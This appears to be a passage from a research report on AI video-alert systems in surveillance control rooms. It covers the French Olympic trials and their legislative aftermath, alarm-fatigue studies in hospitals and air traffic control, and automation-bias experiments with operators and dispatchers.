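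The Paris police recorded 431 alerts during the Paralympics and said 55 of them had let the command room take some action. But the committee found only one police intervention for something that officers would not have detected without the software. It happened near the rowing venue at Vaires-sur-Marne, on an uninhabited island with no permanent patrol. Officers on bicycles could get there fairly quickly, and the police could send a drone to check an alert first.

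The RATP figures also show how easily the word "intervention" can overstate what staff did. In its statement to the committee, the company claimed 62 operational interventions based directly on alerts. According to the committee, staff passed 62 cases to the control post, and a few of these led to someone going to the scene. A buyer comparing products would need to know whether a vendor was counting cases passed on or cases where someone went to the scene.

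The low numbers don't prove that the alerts were useless, because Paris had an exceptional number of police, security staff and volunteers on the ground during the Games, and they would have noticed many problems before an operator did. At one stadium, a camera with the software watched a side entrance where police were already checking everyone who came in. The alerts were more useful in places that nobody was patrolling. That is closer to the situation of a patrol officer working alone, so a true alert about that officer could be more useful than most of those in Paris, provided someone is close enough to respond. SNCF left the software off in stations where nobody could arrive in time.

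The trial offers very little evidence of how often the software missed events, because users rarely checked the video for them. SNCF compared its incident reports with the alerts and found no missed events on the cameras and dates it checked. The Paris police did no such checks on their own initiative. At Vaires-sur-Marne, the software detected two police patrols entering the marked area, and the police confirmed that there had been no others only after the committee asked.

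### Cannes and the railway

Staff in Cannes were the most overwhelmed. During the film festival in May 2024, the system sent 37,194 alerts from 17 cameras in 13 days, or about 119 an hour. One municipal police officer was on duty at a time to deal with them. The imaginary control room described earlier received 72 false alerts an hour from 200 streams, although the Cannes figure includes alerts of all kinds.

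The officers processed 25,639 of the alerts, an average of one every 44 seconds, day and night, while also keeping a log by hand. It is hard to see how they could have examined each picture properly at that speed. None of these alerts required anyone to go to the scene, and the remaining 11,555 got no response. The officers found the work discouraging, and the city concluded that they could have been more useful elsewhere.

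The later Cannes events went better. The city and its supplier raised the threshold for sending alerts, chose better-placed cameras and replaced the handwritten log with an electronic one. Extra screens let officers do other work while they waited for alerts. There were still many errors, but officers said the alerts made more sense. Police checked only one alert on the ground, a weapon alert at the Christmas market. They found a blunt toy sword that someone had won at a fairground stall.

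SNCF's system, by contrast, averaged about 28 alerts a day, few enough for the railway's existing staff to handle alongside their normal work. One operator told the committee that the false alarms didn't bother him because he could always see why they had happened. In an internal survey, five of the six operators wanted the trials to continue. They were a small group of volunteers, so other staff might have been less patient.

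Paris police officers were more divided. One described the software as "maybe the future, not the present". Officers had to use three interfaces and keep a separate spreadsheet of alerts, and they asked for an audible alert so they wouldn't have to keep watching the screen. The police didn't calculate error rates during the Olympics because, they said, officers had not yet made the system part of their work. Commanders preparing for the Games had been reluctant to release people for training or to change procedures that already worked.

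The contrast suggests that staff can tolerate a fairly high share of false alarms when there are few alerts and the mistakes are easy to recognise. About two-thirds of SNCF's abandoned-object alerts were false, yet the operators still wanted to keep the system, although they had more doubts about that feature. Mistakes may be harder to recognise in body-worn video, because an operator who opens a shaky stream halfway through an argument won't know what happened earlier.

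### What French lawmakers did with the results

The committee judged that the system had limited but real operational value and left the decision about its future to politicians. In February 2025 the French Senate concluded that the results were too limited and patchy to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it. It cited users' enthusiasm as one reason for a longer trial. In *Les libertés à l’épreuve des JO*, an article in a human-rights magazine, Dumortier (2026) points out that members of parliament and the committee agreed that the software had not contributed significantly to security at the Games.

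The original permission ran until the end of March 2025. Parliament first tried to extend it through a bill on transport security. The Constitutional Council rejected the extension in April 2025 because it had no connection with the original bill, according to La Quadrature du Net's *Contribution extérieure LQDN 2025-885 DC* (2025). The government then put a two-year extension into its bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics. A group of Socialist members tried to remove it through *Amendement N° CL7* (Allemand, Saulignac and colleagues, 2025), but failed. The permission was now due to end on 31 December 2027, according to Public Sénat's *Loi « RIPOST »*.

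Within months, the government asked for three more years, until the end of 2030, as part of RIPOST, a wider law on everyday crime. It also wanted to allow the software inside buildings open to the public. The earlier law had covered only their surroundings and public roads. During the Senate debate, the Socialist senator Marie-Pierre de la Gontrie listed the evaluation's poor results for crowd movements, abandoned objects and weapons. The interior minister, Laurent Nuñez, replied that the software was indispensable and did no more than help people watching many screens. His case rested on the detectors that had worked in the evaluation.

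The Senate approved the extension in May 2026. A National Assembly committee deleted it in June, after *Amendement N°CL318* (Vicot, Saulignac and colleagues, 2026) cited the evaluation as a reason to end the trial. In July the government proposed an amendment in the Assembly to restore it. *France : le Conseil constitutionnel valide l’essentiel du projet de loi RIPOST* (Başhoruz, 2026) reported that the Constitutional Council upheld almost all of the final law on 14 August, and that the transport minister, Philippe Tabarot, said the software could now be used at the Gare du Nord, in airports and at Marseille's main station. These places have large networks of fixed cameras, so the longer trial will probably produce more evidence about people on railway tracks and abandoned bags than about officers in a fight.

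## Do false alarms make operators slower to respond?

In laboratory experiments, people usually respond more slowly to true alerts when many other alerts are false. Evidence from real workplaces is mixed. Nurses in one study took longer to respond after many alarms that needed no action, but the same team did not find this in a larger study that controlled for other factors. Air traffic controllers were no slower at centres with more false alerts. This research comes from laboratories, hospitals and aviation, so it can only suggest how control-room staff would respond to alerts from body-worn cameras.

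Psychologists call the effect of false alarms "cry wolf", after the fable of the boy whose neighbours stopped believing him. Alert fatigue is a broader term for slower or less frequent response after many alerts that needed no action, including accurate ones, such as those for each train driver at Willesden Green.

### Crying wolf in the laboratory

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied how people react to a threat after an earlier one has come to nothing. His 1984 book, *Cry Wolf*, is mainly about fear, so it is only indirect evidence about control rooms, where an operator can feel calm about an alert and still open the stream at once.

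Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, studied whether people responded to alarms at all. About 90% of participants responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true, a pattern called probability matching. For example, if they expected three in four alarms to be true, they responded to about three in four. The other 10% or so responded to every alarm or to none.

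Probability matching is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. Suppose 75% of alarms are true, and responding to a false one is as bad as ignoring a true one. A person who responds to every alarm is right 75% of the time. Someone who responds to a random 75% of them is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). Ellerby and Tunney, in *Probability Matching on a Simple Simulated Foraging Task*, describe probability matching in people choosing between uncertain rewards, and note that it can reduce their total reward.

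In the invented control room described earlier, the software detected about 11 emergencies a day, but only 0.6% of its alerts were true. An operator who opened a random 0.6% of the alerts would see one of those emergencies about every 15 days. Real operators would probably open more than that. In Cannes, police officers processed 69% of the film festival's alerts, although none of them required anyone to go to the scene. Dealing with alerts was their job, whereas a participant in an experiment may feel freer to ignore some.

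### False alarms compared with misses

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, compared the effects of false alarms and misses. Thirty-two students at the University of Illinois used a joystick to control a drifting target while they monitored a gauge on the same screen. They had to press a key as quickly as possible when the gauge left its safe range. The researchers made the gauge hard to read so that checking it took some effort.

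Each student completed 80 trials of 30 seconds, and the gauge left its safe range in half of them. One group had no help. The other three groups heard a synthesised voice when their warning system detected a failure:

- The perfect system detected all 40 failures and raised no false alarms.
- The false-alarm-prone system also detected all 40 failures, but raised 32 false alarms.
- The miss-prone system raised no false alarms, but detected only 8 failures.

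The students knew which kind of mistake to expect. After a true alert, they pressed the key in an average of 0.41 seconds with the perfect system, 0.37 seconds with the miss-prone system, and 1.69 seconds with the false-alarm-prone system. Students with no warning system averaged 0.91 seconds on comparable trials, so the false alarms made people slower than having no help.

The slower students agreed with 93% of the true alerts but only 35% of the false ones, which suggests that they were checking the gauge before they pressed the key. They still rejected about three true alerts each. In a control room, checking the video is the operator's job, so taking an extra second or so to do it would not be a sign of harmful alert fatigue. Delaying or skipping the check would be more worrying.

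The false alarms also affected the students while the system was silent. These students controlled the target less accurately than students with no warning system, apparently because they kept checking the gauge. They could have ignored it until they heard the voice, because this system never missed a failure. Meyer's distinction between compliance and reliance might instead suggest that false alarms make people less willing to act on an alert without affecting how far they trust silence.

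Dixon and colleagues offer several possible explanations. People notice a false alarm immediately but may never notice a miss, so false alarms could make them distrust the whole system. The voice may also have been distracting, since it spoke in 72 of the 80 trials with the false-alarm-prone system and only 8 with the miss-prone one. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, reports a related eye-tracking experiment with simulated drone flights. Frequent false alarms drew pilots' attention towards the instruments the system was checking and away from their other tasks.

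In a cockpit experiment by Wickens and Colcombe, student pilots complied less with alerts as false alerts became more common, but they flew better. They may have stopped interrupting their flying to deal with each alert. If control-room operators did the same, they might answer calls from the public faster, and their manager could take this as a sign that the alerts were working well.

### What the 70% estimate measures

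Both faulty systems in Dixon and colleagues' experiment were 60% reliable. Reliability here means the share of all cases in which the system is right, including those in which it correctly stays silent:

reliability = (true alerts + correct silences) ÷ all cases

Both systems were right in 48 of 80 trials. The false-alarm-prone system gave 40 true alerts and was correctly silent 8 times, while the miss-prone system gave 8 true alerts and was correctly silent 40 times. But 56% of the false-alarm-prone system's alerts were true, compared with all of the miss-prone system's.

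This difference matters when interpreting a well-known estimate by Wickens and Dixon. Their 2007 review, *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation*, combined results from earlier experiments and concluded that people do worse with a warning system than without one when its reliability is below about 70%. This threshold is for reliability, not precision, so it doesn't mean that at least 70% of alerts must be true. The table compares reliability and precision for four systems.

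| System | Reliability | Precision | Share of events detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dixon's false-alarm-prone system | 60% | 56% | 100% |
| Dixon's miss-prone system | 60% | 100% | 20% |
| Software in the invented control room | 99.9% | 0.6% | 90% |
| Software in the same room that never sends an alert | Over 99.99% | No alerts | 0% |

When emergencies are rare, almost any system will score above 70%, because nearly all its judgments are correct decisions not to send an alert, and software that never sends one scores highest. The 70% estimate may be a reasonable guide for experiments in which half the trials contain a failure, but a vendor could quote 99.9% reliability for software whose alerts are almost all false.

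Even in the laboratory, a single cut-off can't account for both misses and false alarms. Across all trials, the students took 0.82 seconds to respond to a failure with no system, 0.88 seconds with the miss-prone system and 1.91 seconds with the false-alarm-prone system. The difference between the first two times is too small to mean much.

Precision is more useful for predicting whether operators will come to distrust alerts. In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) studied how precision affects response time.

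### How many hospital alarms need action?

Hospitals have much more experience with constant alarms than police control rooms do. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. Monitors on 461 patients produced more than 2.5 million alarms. Most were silent messages on a screen, but about 380,000 made a sound, an average of 187 per bed per day. At that rate, a nurse with two patients would hear roughly 187 alarms in a 12-hour shift.

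Four nurse-researchers checked 12,671 of the heart-rhythm alarms and found that 89% were false. Brushing teeth could set one off. Many of the true alarms were not useful either. In 93% of the 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a potentially fatal fast heartbeat, the episode was too brief to need treatment. These figures leave out one patient whose implanted device was already correcting the fast heartbeat.

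A few patients caused a large share of the alarms, with one accounting for 45% of those the researchers checked. Another patient's monitor averaged 211 alarms an hour over six days because the nurse had not adjusted its settings to suit a long-standing heart condition. If one officer's camera set off most of a control room's alerts, operators might learn to ignore that officer's alerts, which would be dangerous if the officer was later attacked.

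These counts show how many alarms nurses hear, but not whether the alarms slow their responses. Drew and colleagues describe a death that the press reported in 2010. The patient's monitor had sounded several low-heart-rate alarms before the heart stopped, but nobody working on the unit remembered hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. The case shows that staff can fail to respond to true alarms, but their memories alone can't establish whether they had stopped noticing the sound or were too busy to respond.

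### Two studies of nurses' response times

In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues tested whether what psychologists had found in the laboratory also happened in hospitals. They filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours and recorded 5,070 alarms. For alarms that sounded when no clinician was in the room, they measured how long the nurse took to enter or look in. Most of these alarms also sent the nurse a text message with only the room number and the word "monitor".

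The researchers counted an alarm as actionable if it was correct and led, or should have led, to treatment or a consultation. Only 13% of alarms in intensive care and 1% on the general ward were actionable. Most of the others in intensive care were not false, since about three-quarters of all alarms there correctly described the child's condition. The study is therefore better evidence about useless alarms in general than about false ones.

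The table shows how long nurses took to respond to potentially critical alarms, grouped by how many of the same patient's alarms in the previous two hours had needed no action.

| Earlier alarms needing no action | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: 90% answered within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: 90% answered within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 9.8 minutes | 25.0 minutes |
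| 30–79 | 6.3 minutes | 22.5 minutes | 11.6 minutes | 44.6 minutes |
| 80 or more | 16.0 minutes | 32.0 minutes | 8.3 minutes | 63.8 minutes |

In intensive care, the median response time was ten times as long in the group with the most earlier alarms as in the group with the fewest, but the slower group contained only 27 alarms. The ward results are less clear because the median was shortest after 80 or more alarms, while the slowest responses became much slower.

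Alarm fatigue could explain these delays, but so could workload. A nurse whose patients are setting off many alarms may be busy with another child when the next one sounds. Or the nurse may have just left the room after finding a loose sensor, and reasonably think it has come loose again. The study was too small to adjust for how many patients each nurse had or how ill they were. Four of the nurses said they had responded faster because they knew they were on camera.

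The team's second study, published in 2017, took more of these influences into account. It covered 38 nurses and 100 children on one unit, with 551 hours of video. This time, nurses' response times did not depend on how many alarms in the previous two hours had needed no action, according to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017). Nurses responded much faster to alarms for lethal heart rhythms (1.2 minutes) than to other alarms (10.4 minutes).

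Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* lists other influences on response time. Nurses responded faster when they had only one patient or had already responded to an alarm from the same child. They were slower when the child's family was in the room, perhaps because they expected a parent to call for help if something was wrong. They became a little slower with each hour of the shift.

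Nurses took less than a minute on average to respond to alarms that turned out to need action. Bonafide thought this showed that nurses were good at predicting which alarms would matter. If so, much of the delay in the first study may have been sensible prioritising. Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue* blamed slower responses late in the shift on chronic alarm fatigue. Ordinary tiredness is at least as likely an explanation, because the study found no effect on response time from recent alarms that had needed no action.

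The second study does not rule out a long-term effect. Nurses with less than a year's experience responded faster, possibly because the others had gradually become used to the alarms, though new nurses might also be less sure which alarms they can ignore. And if nearly all alarms on a ward are useless, even the nurses with the fewest recent alarms have probably heard thousands that needed no action. Comparing them with colleagues who had just heard a few dozen more may reveal little about how years of alarms have affected both groups.

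### New evidence from emergency departments

More recent research in Sweden suggests that busy staff may prioritise the most urgent alarms. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, analysed 396,011 monitor alarms from three hospitals. In the two busier departments, an alarm sounded every 30 seconds on average. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm high-severity alarms and 132 seconds to confirm low-severity ones.

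Response times rose with the number of alarms, but only very slightly for urgent ones. An extra 128 alarms an hour was associated with a one-second increase in response time for high-severity alarms, while fewer than five extra alarms an hour were associated with the same increase for low-severity alarms. If that relationship held across the whole range, the 120 alarms an hour in the busier departments would add about 25 seconds to low-severity responses and about one second to high-severity ones.

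As with the acknowledgements at Willesden Green, confirming an alarm does not show that anyone went to help. It is also hard to tell whether more alarms caused the delays, because a department with more alarms probably has more patients to treat. Still, the difference between severity levels would be hard to explain if staff had stopped noticing alarms in general.

Staff might also delay because many alarms soon stop on their own. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) counted 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit, and 87% of them lasted 30 seconds or less. A nurse who waited 30 seconds before responding would avoid most trips to the bedside. The study did not measure how nurses responded, but it shows why waiting could be tempting. An operator who receives alerts about arguments that usually calm down could learn the same habit, and then respond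 half a minute late when an argument becomes an attack.

### Why air traffic controllers may be different

Air traffic control provides some of the best evidence against a simple cry-wolf effect. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) used radar records to examine 497 alerts at five centres. Each alert warned that two aircraft might come too close together, and 47% of them were false. At centres with more false alerts, controllers were no more likely to miss a true alert or respond to it late, and aircraft were no more likely to come too close together.

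About 53% of the alerts in the air traffic study were true, almost the same precision as the false-alarm-prone system in Dixon and colleagues' experiment. That system slowed students down a great deal, so precision alone cannot explain how people respond. However, Dixon and colleagues compared false alarms with a perfect system, whereas the air traffic study compared centres that all had some false alerts. The air traffic study also included only five centres, so it could easily have missed a small effect.

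Controllers often acted before the alert appeared. They watch the traffic continuously on radar, so by the time an alert appears they have often already seen that two aircraft are getting close and may have a plan for them. If the alert is false, they can probably see why, perhaps because one aircraft is about to turn. The students had to interrupt another task to read a difficult gauge, so each false alarm took them more effort to check.

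Other research confirms that controllers receive many unhelpful alerts. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that nuisance alerts made up 62% of aircraft-conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings in American en-route control. These estimates are not good evidence that controllers ignore only useless alerts, because they were based partly on whether and when controllers responded, so the researchers could have counted a true alert that a controller wrongly ignored as a nuisance.

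False alerts were even more common in West African upper airspace, where *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) found that 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months were false. Controllers received only about one a day, so the alerts could hardly have taken much of their time. But if nearly every alert in the past year had been false, a controller might reasonably doubt the next one.

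### Distrust, overload and habituation

Slow responses can have different causes. An operator who distrusts alerts notices them but expects them to be false. An overloaded operator might believe every alert but be too busy to check them all promptly. A habituated operator stops noticing a familiar sound or banner.

Overload alone can cause long delays. If alerts reach the invented control room at random and checking them takes up 40% of one operator's time, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about 7 seconds before the operator starts on a new one. With twice as many streams, the operator would be busy 80% of the time and the average wait would rise to 40 seconds, even if the operator fully trusted every alert.

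That calculation leaves out the operator's other work, such as answering calls. It also treats all alerts equally, whereas staff who can recognise the urgent ones will deal with them first. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, a 2026 review, describes how nurses responsible for several patients may have to choose between alarms that sound at the same time. Better precision would help an overloaded nurse only if it meant fewer alarms. If every alarm were true but the number stayed the same, the nurse would have just as many to answer, and probably more work after each one.

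An experiment could separate these explanations by varying the number of alerts and their precision independently. One group of operators might receive 10 alerts an hour, half of them true. A second group would receive 10 an hour, with one in 20 true. If the second group responded more slowly, that would suggest distrust, because both groups had the same number of alerts to check. A third group would receive 100 an hour, also with one in 20 true. If this group was slower than the second even when its operators had nothing else to do, habituation would be a more likely explanation than overload.

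The hospital studies didn't control alarms in this way. Patients who caused more alarms may also have needed more care, and both could delay the nurse. The laboratory experiments provide better evidence of cause and effect, but they tested students who had used a warning system for less than an hour, so they can't show what happens after a year.

### What would carry over to a control room?

When an alert arrives, an operator watching over patrol officers will often know less about the situation than an air traffic controller would. A controller can follow two aircraft for several minutes beforehand. If the first sign of trouble in a private house is an alert from the officer's camera, the operator has no earlier view to compare it with.

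In this respect, the operator is more like a nurse outside the patient's room who receives a text message saying "monitor". But checking is much easier for the operator, who can open the stream without leaving the desk, while a nurse may have to leave one sick child to look at another. Operators have less reason to postpone a 20-second check than nurses have to postpone a walk down the corridor, so delays in a control room with enough staff would probably be shorter than the hospital delays of ten minutes or more.

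The problem could be worse with body-worn cameras if fewer of their alerts are true. About half the alerts in Dixon and colleagues' experiment and at the air traffic centres were true. Software watching for rare attacks on officers might be closer to the children's ward, where 1% of alarms needed action. Nurses there seem to have coped partly by recognising which alarms were likely to matter. An operator could do something similar if the alert showed the words that had triggered it, since "drop the knife" is more worrying than a complaint about a parking ticket. If every alert showed only "possible escalation", the operator would have to open the stream to find out whether it mattered.

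Distrust could also spread from one type of alert to another. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* warns that controllers may start to disregard other alarms that sound the same as a frequent false one. The same could happen in Fusus, which combines alerts from several companies' software. If fight alerts and emergency-button alerts looked alike on the screen, an operator who had dismissed dozens of mistaken fight alerts might respond more slowly to an officer's emergency button, even though a person had pressed it.

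An agency could learn more from its own records than from any of these comparisons. For each alert, it would need to record whether the alert was true, how long the operator took to open the stream, how many alerts had arrived in the previous hour and whether the operator was already handling a call. Without these records, a drop in responses would be as hard to explain as the one at Willesden Green.

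## When do operators rely on alerts too much?

People tend to rely too much on a warning system when it is usually right, they have other work to do and checking takes effort. In one experiment, students with an automated aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Professionals don't always behave this way. Police officers in one study trusted a computer's advice only when it matched their own judgement, and live alerts made little difference to emergency dispatchers in Copenhagen. None of these people were monitoring footage from body-worn cameras.

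### Acting on a wrong alert and trusting silence

Automation bias means relying on a machine's output, or lack of output, instead of checking the available evidence. It can cause errors of commission, in which the operator acts on a false alert despite contrary evidence, for example by sending a car to a "fight" when the stream shows two friends hugging. It can also cause errors of omission, in which the operator overlooks an event because no alert came. For example, an operator might miss an officer struggling in plain view on an open stream because the map shows no red ring.

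Both definitions depend on what the operator could have seen. Sending help after an alert from a dark, silent stream may turn out to be a mistake, but nothing on the screen contradicted the alert. Relying on the absence of an alert is not always a mistake either. In the invented control room described earlier, the chance that a given ten-second judgment contains an emergency falls from 1 in 144,000 to about 1 in 1.4 million if the software sends no alert, so an operator who looks elsewhere will nearly always be right. To show that people rely on a system too much, researchers have to compare them with people who do the same job without it.

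### What students missed when the aid was silent

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published such a comparison in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes how 80 students completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes each. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. They also had to press the right button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point, which happened 100 times in all.

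Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned them that the aid could make mistakes but said the gauges and map were always accurate. The aid gave no message for six events and a wrong instruction for another six. The table shows the average number of correct responses. The 6.0 figure is the total minus the other unaided results.

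| Events | Students with the aid | Students without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid announced correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid did not announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 with a wrong instruction from the aid | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid followed about two-thirds of its wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of the students followed all six. They still did better overall than those without it, because the aid was right so often. Whether such a system is worth having therefore depends on how serious its mistakes are. If the few events it misses include attacks on officers, eleven extra correct responses to routine events may not make up for those misses.

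The aided students underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. Those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for the gauges tended to make more errors of both kinds. The students answered these questions after the flights, so some may have been explaining their mistakes in hindsight. Still, the results suggest that an agency can't learn how much its operators depend on alerts just by asking whether they trust the alerts.

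Pilots can also rely too much on alerts. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which a display falsely reported an engine fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine, although other instruments could have shown them there was no fire. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire.

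The students' 41% miss rate would not carry over directly to a control room. Without the aid, a student could watch four gauges and a map well enough to notice nearly everything. No operator can watch 200 streams that well, so most emergencies would go unseen without software. Relying on alerts could do more harm when a supervisor is following one officer through a dangerous arrest, because the supervisor, watching without software, might have noticed an attack that the software missed.

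### Why experience and instructions are not enough

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They concluded that both experts and novices make errors of omission and commission, that practice does not overcome the problem, and that it also occurs in teams. They attribute the problem mainly to how people divide their attention. People with several tasks look less often at whatever the machine is monitoring because their other tasks require more attention.

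On this account, experience can make over-reliance worse. An operator who has checked a reliable system a hundred times and found nothing wrong has learned that checking is usually a waste of time. An instruction to verify every alert goes against that experience and doesn't give the operator any more time.

In a second experiment, Skitka tested three ways of instructing 144 students, some working alone and others in pairs. The group told that they could check the aid's instructions followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong ones. The group told that they must check followed 3.31, and the group taught about both kinds of error and how to avoid them followed 2.59. Only this last group did significantly better than the others.

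That result is more hopeful than Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training can't prevent automation bias, but even the third group followed 43% of the wrong instructions. Adding the word "Verify" to each message did not help. Adding a second person, who also had arithmetic problems to solve, did not help either.

None of these measures reduced errors of omission. One likely reason is that a wrong alert prompts the operator to check something, but nothing prompts a check when the software misses an event. To catch every miss, an operator would have to keep watching all the streams, which is the work the software was meant to replace.

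Operators may also be less likely to correct a wrong alert when doing so takes more effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work, or if they had a favourable attitude towards AI. A control room could discourage corrections in the same way if staff could accept an alert with one click but had to write an explanation to reject it.

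### Police officers, cadets and dispatchers

The evidence of over-reliance is weaker for professionals doing familiar work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine gave paid online workers tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing tasks like those in their own jobs found much weaker signs of bias or none.

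Friso Selten, Marcel Robeer and Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen studied how police officers responded to recommendations from predictive software. Their article, *‘Just like I thought’*, compares automation bias with confirmation bias, the tendency to accept information that supports one's existing beliefs. The officers trusted the software only when it agreed with their own judgement, according to ALGOPOL's *New publication about the influence of (explainable) AI on police officers’ judgment* (2023). Explaining the recommendations to them did not change this.

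Operators who think this way should be hard to mislead with a false alert, but they may also dismiss a true one. For example, an operator who knows that a particular officer always shouts during arrests might close the stream too soon when that officer is in trouble. The finding is less useful when an alert comes from a house the operator has not seen before, because they may have no earlier judgement for it to confirm or contradict.

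Military cadets also seem less suggestible than the general public. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice that could be wrong, which they believed came from either an AI system or a human analyst, and they could change their answer.

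The cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the public did. They paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was than to whether it was a person or a machine. Across the experiment, participants rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training, including training with AI, may explain the difference. But the cadets were also much better at the task, identifying 77% of aircraft correctly in the practice rounds, compared with 52% for the public, which is barely better than guessing. People who know the right answer have less reason to change it. If that explains the result, skill at reading shaky police footage may protect operators better than general knowledge about AI. The experiment only tested how people respond to advice, not what they miss when no advice comes.

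Researchers are still gathering evidence from police. The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, lists a ten-minute survey on decision-making for which researchers are seeking at least 120 people with experience in law enforcement or intelligence. Researchers can use a survey to test how people respond to advice, but they can't use it to measure what people stop noticing during a long shift.

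The study in the setting most like a police control room took place at Copenhagen's emergency medical service. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested software that listened to emergency calls and estimated every second how likely it was that the patient's heart had stopped. When the estimate crossed a threshold, the software either showed an alert on the dispatcher's main screen or suppressed it, at random.

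The software found 85% of cardiac arrests, compared with 77.5% for dispatchers, but only 17.8% of its alerts were for real arrests. Among confirmed arrests that had triggered an alert, dispatchers recognised 93.1% when they could see the alert and 90.5% when they could not. That difference could easily be due to chance. In both groups, they took about 1.7 minutes to recognise an arrest, although the alert had appeared about 20 seconds earlier on average.

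Dispatchers failed to recognise 22 cardiac arrests despite an alert on the screen, so the problem in this study was that they followed alerts too rarely. Their caution was understandable, since more than four in five alerts were false. But acting on every alert would have identified 54 more cardiac arrests over the 16-month study, while adding about 1,500 emergency ambulance dispatches, an increase of 2.7%. The trial was designed to detect a ten-point improvement in recognition, so it can't rule out a smaller benefit.

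The suppressed alerts also provide some evidence about what dispatchers do when no alert appears. Dispatchers did not know whether the software was running unless they saw an alert, and they still recognised nine in ten of these arrests without one, so they were evidently not waiting for the software. However, a dispatcher is already talking to the caller and asking about the patient, while an operator with 200 streams may have no reason to open a particular one until an alert arrives.

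### Ignoring a noisy detector and trusting a quiet one

The same operator can have alert fatigue with one detector and rely too much on another. Operators learn to ignore a fight detector that sends false alerts all day. If a gun detector in the same control room has sent two alerts in a year and both were true, the operator may act on the third without checking it and assume that there are no guns whenever the detector sends no alert.

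Steady accuracy seems to encourage this trust. According to a review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, people make more automation-bias errors with a system that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Operators who regularly see a detector fail have a reason to keep checking it. A better detector may cause fewer errors but may leave its operator less prepared for those that remain.

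A single noisy detector can also cause both problems. At the Cannes film festival, the officer on duty was processing an alert every 44 seconds and can't have had much time to look at anything else. An operator in that position may rush through the flagged streams and never look at the unflagged ones. An alarming label can make this worse. If a stream marked "weapon" shows an officer holding a torch, the operator may keep watching to be sure and miss an attack on another officer in an unflagged stream.

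Some systems leave operators no choice but to trust that no alert means no threat. ZeroEyes, which sells gun detection for fixed cameras, has reviewers check each possible gun. The company told Undark (*As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*) that the reviewers' screens stay blank until the software identifies one. This limits how much they see of people's daily lives, and they can still reject false alarms, but they can't notice a gun that the software has missed.

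An agency would also find it harder to notice that operators rely too much on the absence of alerts than to notice alert fatigue. If operators start ignoring alerts, the log will show longer response times. But it won't show that they have stopped looking at unflagged streams, so the agency may learn of the problem only when an officer reports an attack that nobody in the control room saw.

### Why people miss rare events

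Even an operator who checks every alert may fail to recognise an emergency, because nearly all the checks will show nothing wrong. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for tools in pictures of overlapping objects. People missed about 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and about 30% when only one picture in 100 did.

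Haste is part of the explanation. After many empty pictures, people get used to answering "no" quickly, and they can catch many of their mistakes if they can correct their last answer. An operator who has closed the stream and moved on to another alert may not be able to.

The effect seems to depend on how rare each target is. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched baggage for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Operators might likewise become good at recognising common events, such as loud arguments, but miss rarer and more serious ones, such as an officer losing consciousness.

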